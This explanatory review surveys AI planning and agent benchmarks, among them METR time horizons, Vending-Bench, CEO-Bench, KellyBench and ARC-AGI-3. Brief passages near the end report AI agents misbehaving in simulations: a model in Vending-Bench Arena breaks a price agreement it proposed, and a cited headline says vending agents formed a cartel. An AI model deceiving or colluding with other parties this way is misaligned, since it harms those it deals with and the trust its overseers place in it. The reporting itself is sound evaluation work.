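GPT-4o scored 65.6% in SDP and 91.1% in TriFlow, but only 2.2% in another system that Jeong and colleagues list. The model was the same in all three, so the differences must come mainly from the software around it. In SDP, for example, before the model chooses, the environment removes options that break the budget or other constraints, so the model doesn't have to check them itself.

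The verifier loop had a similar advantage, because its critics gave the model feedback based on the same benchmark constraints that later determined its score. This is a reasonable way to measure what a good verifier adds, but it is weaker evidence about planning a trip for someone whose requirements nobody has turned into code.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a better idea of what current models can do without such help. It tested 15 models with search tools but no checker to correct their plans. GPT-5.6 did best, producing fully correct itineraries for 46.2% of the 533 solvable requests. The median model did so for 6.6%.

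GPT-5.6 satisfied the traveller's unstated needs in only 46.3% of the cases where they applied, but met every other kind of requirement at least 86.7% of the time. For example, the model has to work out which facilities a hotel should have for a disabled or elderly traveller. The checker compares the model's choice with a fixed list for each type of traveller, so some failures may reflect disagreement with the list rather than poor planning.

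### Why few real tasks have a sound verifier

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong plan. VAL can be sound because the PDDL file defines exactly what counts as correct. TravelPlanner's scripts can check whether a hotel is in the database and within budget, but not whether the real hotel has closed or the traveller would enjoy the trip.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier can take a lot of work to build, and that some tasks, such as improving an essay, have no formal standard to check against. A simulator can be used instead, but someone has to write that too, and it may leave out the problems that occur in practice. Software is an intermediate case because unit tests can reject many faulty programs automatically, but a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

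An imperfect verifier can still help, but more rounds don't make its approval more trustworthy. Suppose a model's plans are right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct plan and one in ten wrong ones. The first plan it accepts is right with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81.$$

If the task is harder and only 3% of the plans are right, the same checker's approval is correct 24% of the time. The loop will still usually return a plan if it runs long enough, but most of those plans will be wrong.

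SDP, which uses a language model to check each step, shows a similar pattern outside planning. Jeong and colleagues tested it on questions that require combining several facts. When the checker certified that the system had reached its goal, the final answer was right 79% of the time on HotpotQA but only 60% on MuSiQue, a harder set with longer chains of facts.

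## Why does success fall as tasks grow longer?

Models do worse on longer plans, much as they did on MuSiQue's longer chains of facts. o1-preview, for example, solved nearly all of PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems but fewer than a quarter of the larger ones. Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, but that leaves a lot unexplained. Some long tasks go wrong at the first decision, and a "long" task doesn't always have many steps.

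### Steps, text and time

A task can be long because it takes many steps, because the model has to keep a lot of text in view, or because a person would need a lot of time for it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, that researchers often treat the number of steps and the amount of text as the same thing. An agent can take thousands of steps with little text in view if the software around it summarises or discards earlier steps. Finding one clause in a thousand-page contract involves a lot of text but hardly any steps. Human time is a separate measure, since a proof that takes a mathematician a month may fit on one page.

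Measuring task length by human time also requires a rule about what counts as one task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. A typical long task in METR's measure is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

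### If every step carries the same risk

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

| Success per step | Half of all runs have failed by | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
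| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time looks almost perfect on a one-step test but fails half of its 69-step runs. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9% would barely change its one-step score, but would let it handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The model assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of error at the next, and that errors can't be repaired. The last assumption suits a plan written all at once, because VAL rejects the whole plan for one illegal action. It suits an agent less well, since an agent can notice an error and try again.

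The $p^n$ model also assumes that all tasks carry the same risk of failure per step. Suppose instead that half of a benchmark's tasks have a 0.1% risk per step and the other half have a 5% risk. At 69 steps the average success rate is 48%, close to the 50% that a uniform risk of 1% gives. At 690 steps the mixed benchmark still gives 25%, because about half of the easier tasks succeed, while the uniform risk gives 0.1%. So success that falls more slowly than $p^n$ may only mean that the tasks differ in difficulty.

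### Sokoban corridors

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses Sokoban puzzles in which length is almost the only difficulty. Ordinary Sokoban is hard because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, but these puzzles are simple corridors with little to decide. Reasoning models still did steadily worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suspect that errors build up and that a model writing its answer in a single pass can't recover from them.

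The models improved only modestly when they could use tools that read PDDL, check plans and search for solutions. A solver can easily handle a corridor, so many of the remaining failures probably happened before the search began. If a model miscounts the squares in a row of identical characters, it gives the solver the wrong puzzle. Monti and colleagues also think the models are probably weak at counting characters and at keeping track of a simple state for a long time. Their result is good evidence that length alone can cause failure, but a longer corridor also makes the text of the map longer.

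### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar result had caused much more argument in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek R1, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves.

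The models did well on small versions of the puzzles and failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy was at or near zero by about ten discs. The models also began to write less reasoning near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

Success on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as discs are added, even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so under the constant-error model it roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of seven-disc puzzles and under 1% of nine-disc puzzles.

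Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with help from Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that models sometimes stopped early to avoid the limit. When asked for a program that prints the moves, rather than a list of them, models could handle 15 discs. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be together, had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, but Apple's scoring had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

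The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about output limits holds only for the largest towers. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need over 300,000, far more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Eight discs need about 2,500 and ten need about 10,000, so a model would have to write out the whole solution several times to reach the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests with changes to meet the objections. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs when the test included only solvable puzzles, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

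Lawsen's program test measures whether a model can express the correct method as a program, which a computer then carries out. That's good enough for most practical purposes, because an agent can write and run a program. But the test doesn't measure how reliably the model could make the 32,767 moves itself.

Task length does not easily explain one of Apple's observations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but no more than about five in a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. Its risk of error per move was much higher in River Crossing than in the Tower of Hanoi.

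### Carrying out a plan and finding one

A model can fail a long puzzle because it can't find the solution or because it can't carry out a solution it knows. Apple's test that gave models the method in the prompt suggests that they failed the Tower of Hanoi because they couldn't carry it out.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the prompt specified which words to look up, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. Even small models could do a single step almost perfectly, but accuracy fell as the turns went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

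Success also fell faster than a fixed risk of error per step would predict. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones, so one error seems to make others more likely. Reasoning models mostly did not show this effect. GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in a single answer.

Software can do most of the work of tracking progress through a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, an ordinary model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call covered one move and included the strategy and the current position, but not the history. The system repeated calls until one answer led the vote by a large enough margin. The model never had to find a plan, and the voting removed errors before they could affect later moves. If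 a model has a known method and a clear description of the current state, it seems the number of steps need not be an obstacle.

This helps to explain why some models failed at a few hundred Hanoi moves, or at 25 moves in a corridor, while a model from the same period wrote a valid 1,729-step plan in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. A model would need to make fewer than one error in about 2,500 steps to have an even chance of writing a plan that long. The Apple tests also used older models, and PDDL gives every object and place its own name, so the model doesn't have to count identical squares. The 1,729-step plan is the longest success among hundreds of attempts, and the same models failed on many tasks with shorter solutions. The number of steps a model can manage varies too much with the kind of step to be given as a single figure.

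### Early commitments

Some steps also matter much more than others. In the Spanner domain, a plan fails as soon as the worker walks past a spanner the job needs, even if the later actions are sensible.

According to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, this kind of mistake explains much of the trouble that agents have with long tasks. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a rule that always takes the best-looking next action:

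$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a),$$

where $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is a score for how good action $a$ looks in state $s$. The score doesn't have to reflect what happens later. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule that prefers action $a$ to action $b$ somewhere, there is a world in which choosing greedily by score earns nothing, while the best route earns an arbitrarily large reward. Roughly, $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to the reward. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, doesn't guarantee finding the best route either. If it ranks plans by the same scores, enough high-scoring dead ends will push the best route off the list after the first step. In some of these worlds, a planner that simulates just one step ahead finds the best route.

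These are worst-case results about worlds built to make the rule fail. One-step lookahead would also fail if the dead end were placed a little further away. Experiments are needed to find out whether real tasks contain such traps.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small ordinary model, to answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, it might go from the film to the director, the birthplace, and then the country. The researchers supplied a part of the database guaranteed to contain a correct route. They kept the model and the scores the same and changed only whether it chose links by taking the best next one, using beam search, or briefly simulating what would follow.

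Accuracy fell as routes grew longer under greedy choice, beam search and lookahead, but it fell more slowly with lookahead. Some links were traps, which scored well immediately but led to a worse part of the database. Greedy choice and beam search often took a trap at the first decision, while lookahead did so much less often. Greedy choice and beam search also rarely recovered from an early error.

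In the most informative test, the researchers fixed the first action. All three methods performed about equally well when that action was correct, and all three failed when it led into a trap. Most of the difference between the methods in these tasks therefore came from the first decision. The constant-error model can't account for this, because if every step has a 99% chance of being right, guaranteeing one of them raises the chance of success by only about 1%.

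Wang and colleagues then built a fuller version of lookahead called FLARE. It simulates many possible continuations, uses their outcomes to revise the value of the first action, takes that action, and plans again from the new state. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The evidence that lookahead helps is stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The simulations used the exact rules of the environment, which an agent in an office or a shop doesn't have. Reasoning also doesn't have to be greedy, because a reasoning model can try out a line of action in its chain of thought before it acts, as Gemini 3 Pro seems to do in Blocksworld. Early commitments are probably more dangerous when their consequences take a long time to appear, as in the simulated businesses of Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench.

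### METR's time horizon

Counting steps doesn't work well for ordinary jobs, because nobody can say how many steps there are in fixing a bug. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's version from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of work to many hours, and a program can score each one. To find the human time, METR pays professionals to attempt a task with the same instructions as the model and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model gets six runs at each task. Staff check the runs for cheating, and METR then fits a curve:

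$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ depends on the model's ability, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times start without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

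The two readings give a simple check of the constant-error model. Suppose each minute of human work carries the same risk. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length $t$ is $0.5^{t/h}$, and it equals 80% when

$$\frac{t}{h} = \frac{\log 0.8}{\log 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% one. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

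GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on very long ones than a constant risk of error would suggest. At four times its 50% horizon, about nine hours, the constant-risk model predicts 6% success, while a curve through METR's two readings gives about 24%. The exact numbers depend on METR's choice of curve, and the uncertainty for a single language model is large.

Success most likely falls because longer tasks more often contain something the model can't do. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a long series of equally risky steps, GPT-5 would have mixed results on nearly all of them. Instead, it seems to fail mainly on the tasks that contain something it can't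 do.

### The latest estimates

The table gives 50% horizons on the January 2026 task set. The first five come from METR, and the last comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
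| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its task set, mostly because the tasks were different. METR (2026) reports that a March 2026 correction to the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the first five figures may be slightly too high.

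Claude Opus 4.6 has such a wide interval because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR needs failed tasks to find an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

The trend is clearer than the individual figures. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

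In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR assessed models on new tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack the automatic scoring that made the original tests easy to run and makes coding and mathematics easy to train on.

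### Criticisms of the time horizon

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all tasks in the set lack valid human timings. A model's horizon can also depend on a few tasks. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range, according to *how to game the metr plot*. A developer could have raised its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, by training on the topics those tasks covered.

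In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR found many of its testers through its staff's professional networks, used only about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed, so the effect of the pay is hard to guess. Most of the original tasks came from HCAST, and Witkin found that about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify had public solutions that a model might have seen in training.

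Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by redoing the analysis in several ways, each of which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are longer than they seem, and the trend itself could be wrong.

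Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicts held-out results better than METR's. The exponential trend remains, but some of the early progress looks less impressive.

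Another complaint is that 50% is a low standard. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which businesses care about most. This is a good reason to look at the 80% horizon as well. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

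The most serious doubt concerns the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. They rarely involve other people, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. In METR's first study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, as Witkin stresses. Those models are now old, but METR says that agents still do worse on messy tasks and that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In January 2026, one of METR's main researchers warned that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026).

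### OpenAI's research tasks

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported success rates for the tasks that the company's researchers assign to agents.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the constant-error model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The agents' 46% success rate on the shorter tasks should therefore have fallen to about 21% on the longer ones, and the 23% rate in March to about 5%. The actual fall was much smaller in both months. Real research tasks, like METR's, seem to vary in difficulty for reasons other than length.

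The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

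OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). People learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also delegate harder work, which would hide real progress.

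The November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own. The earlier September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also counted successes in which a researcher had stepped in. These made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. For that edition, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

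In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the company data to estimate 80% horizons for real work. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where Naam adjusted the figure in the agents' favour to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Naam calculates that extending METR's trend to newer models overstates OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33.

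Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Researchers' requests can also be vague in ways that METR's instructions aren't, and Naam's adjustment for that is only an estimate. But even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of about threefold, in the direction that METR's own findings on messy tasks would predict. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a real research task, OpenAI's success rates are a better guide than METR's horizon.

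## How well do models strategise in simulated businesses and games?

OpenAI's researchers mostly give agents tasks that have an end, such as launching a training run or analysing results. Running a shop is open-ended, and the shopkeeper never sees why customers stay away. Evaluators test strategic reasoning under these conditions by having agents run simulated companies, manage betting accounts and play unfamiliar games, then counting the money or points they finish with.

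These tests drop most of the assumptions behind classical planning. Someone stocking a vending machine has to guess what will sell, pay for the stock before knowing whether the guess was right, and keep enough cash for the next order. A supplier may also close, or a rival may cut prices.

| Test | Task | Hidden from the agent | Others who respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a vending machine for a simulated year | Demand, suppliers' honesty | Suppliers and customers |
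| Vending-Bench Arena | The same, next to rival machines | The rivals' plans as well | Other models |
| CEO-Bench | Run a software company for 500 simulated days | Customers' budgets and satisfaction | Customers and a competitor |
| KellyBench | Bet on a football season | The true chance of each result | None, since the results are historical |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve unfamiliar games | The rules and the goal | None |

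### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, which also lets AI agents run real shops, makes the benchmark *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It looks for suppliers on the internet, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

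Only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so making a profit takes some competent trading. The test ends early for any agent that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

In September 2026, the leaderboard included these averages over five runs:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
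| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |

GPT-6 Astra is probably better at this than Claude Opus 5, but five runs can't show whether Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.7. Their averages differ by $245. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is

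$$\sqrt{\frac{2094^2 + 1181^2}{5}} \approx 1075$$

dollars, more than four times the difference itself. If they are already standard errors, the uncertainty is larger still.

Progress over time is clearer. In February, Opus 4.6's $8,000 was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's total of about $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, seven other models had higher averages than Opus 4.6.

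Andon Labs found that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Steady tool use mostly requires staying on task, while getting good prices requires judgement about other people. GPT-5.1 dealt poorly with suppliers. It paid $2.40 a can for soda, and once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business.

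The simulated suppliers are also a weak point of the test. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the Princeton researchers who built CEO-Bench objected that an AI-simulated supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Part of a high score may therefore come from skill at persuading another language model.

### Running a software company

CEO-Bench uses fixed rules rather than a language model to decide how the market reacts. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and one million dollars, and it goes bankrupt if its cash drops below zero. The agent manages the company by writing Python code that can call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables.

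The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and server capacity, and negotiates with large customers. It pays most costs immediately, but revenue may come weeks later. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, and a business cycle changes how much they will spend.

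The researchers first ran fourteen models three times each and ranked them by their best run. This table shows some of the results from June 2026.

| Entrant | Best final cash | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | 0, but one run stopped early |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 2 |
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.4 million | 0 |
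| Kimi K2.6 | $0.1 million | 1 |

Only the top three models finished above their starting capital. Fable 5's result needs a qualification because the model refused to continue one run and Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two.

Ranking models by their best run can overstate how well they usually do. Fable 5 was the only model to make a profit in more than one run, so Opus 4.8 lost money in two of its three runs, though it never went bankrupt. A model with a one-in-three chance of making a profit in each run would make a profit in at least one of three runs about 70% of the time. All the runs used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how a model would do in a different market.

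The simple rule, which never calls a language model, beat eleven of the fourteen models. It fixes prices and usage limits, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The comparison favours the rule, because the researchers tried many settings in the simulator and kept the best one, whereas a model had to learn about the market while its money ran down. The rule shows that a steady strategy could earn $15.8 million, but a manager without a simulator to practise on might not have found that strategy.

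There was certainly room to do better, as the researchers roughly estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion.

The final balance also doesn't show how a model earned it. Opus 4.8 won more customers than GPT-5.5 early on but had none left by the middle of the simulation, while GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs. It survived every run but ended even its best one with less than half its starting money.

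When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. So losing track over a long period isn't the models' only problem, although a shorter simulation also leaves less time for an investment to pay off. Removing the competitor made the task much easier.

The researchers have since tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It finished above one million dollars, as did Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but the simple rule beats every model in the newer results. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both beat the rule in June, so the researchers must have changed the simulator, the rule or the scoring, and the two sets of results should not be combined.

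### Betting on a football season

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning based *KellyBench* on real events so that they didn't have to invent a market. Agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season round by round, aiming to grow their bankroll as much as possible. They received detailed statistics on the teams and earlier matches. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that eight systems were tested.

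The agent has to estimate each team's chances and also decide how much to stake. The standard answer to the second problem is the Kelly criterion. If a winning bet earns $b$ dollars for each dollar staked, and wins with probability $p$, the share of the bankroll that gives the fastest long-run growth is

$$f^* = p - \frac{1-p}{b}.$$

If the result is zero or less, the best stake is nothing.

An agent that overestimates its chances can lose heavily by following the formula. Suppose a winning bet earns $1.50 per dollar staked. If the agent thinks it has a 45% chance of winning, the formula recommends staking 8.3% of its bankroll. If the true chance is 40%, the bet only breaks even on average, and an agent that stakes 8.3% of its bankroll on each of a hundred such bets will typically lose about 40% of its money, because the losses compound.

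Every model lost money on average. The best had an average return of −8% over five runs, and some models lost everything in some runs. Each run took 500 to 1,000 tool calls, so the agents had many chances to change course.

This is weaker evidence of bad strategy than it sounds, because most people who bet on football also lose. Bookmakers' odds already reflect a great deal of information and include a profit margin, so an agent could forecast matches well and still have no advantage over the bookmaker.

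An agent that never placed a bet would have had a return of zero, better than any model's average. A good strategist would have tested its forecasts on earlier seasons, noticed that they didn't beat the odds, and bet little or nothing. The models may have bet anyway because they were told to make the bankroll grow. The season's results were public long before the test, so a model might have remembered some of them, though the losses suggest this didn't help much.

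### Finding out the rules and the goal

Unlike KellyBench, which gives the agent a familiar task (betting) and a clear goal, ARC-AGI-3 provides neither rules nor a goal. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The agent gets a small turn-based game and a few unexplained actions, and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. At least two people solved each of the 135 games without special training.

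The first models scored almost nothing. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that, most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the bucket before pouring.

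Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

Sometimes an early success hurt later play. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching and pushing shapes. The model treated the win as confirmation, carried the assumption into the second level, and never recovered. This error resembles the early commitments that ruin long plans, but it concerned the rules of the game.

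Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Standard set-up | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the Opus 4.8 score and adds that people reliably score above 90%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the December score for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, according to *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* on the Japanese site ASCII.jp. The spring analysis therefore describes earlier models' failures well but is a poor guide to current models.

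The right-hand column shows how much a score can depend on memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. With OpenAI's settings, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material when space ran short, the model's score rose almost fivefold, though nobody had taught it anything about the games. Some of the earlier failures may have had the same cause. GPT-5.5 found the right idea in one game but kept switching to other ideas, and a model that can't see why it chose a theory could easily seem indecisive.

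According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software around the model) that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the harness for Astra's 99.9% in a different setup. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate score for Astra with a good memory, and 62.7% is its score when it has to rely on its own notes.

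Solving these games doesn't mean a model can run a business, because the games are small closed worlds without other players, and a wrong move rarely matters later. ARC Prize itself doesn't consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence.

### Opponents who respond

Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals to the vending business. Several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another, trade, or compete on price, but each is scored on its own balance.

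A recent series of six runs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 sell goods on a busy tourist street. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost the sellers $1.50 each. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched the new price.

Whether the price cut was good strategy depends on how the others respond. Suppose all customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. With $N$ bottles sold a day, each machine earns

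$$\frac{N}{3} \times \$0.65 \approx \$0.22N$$

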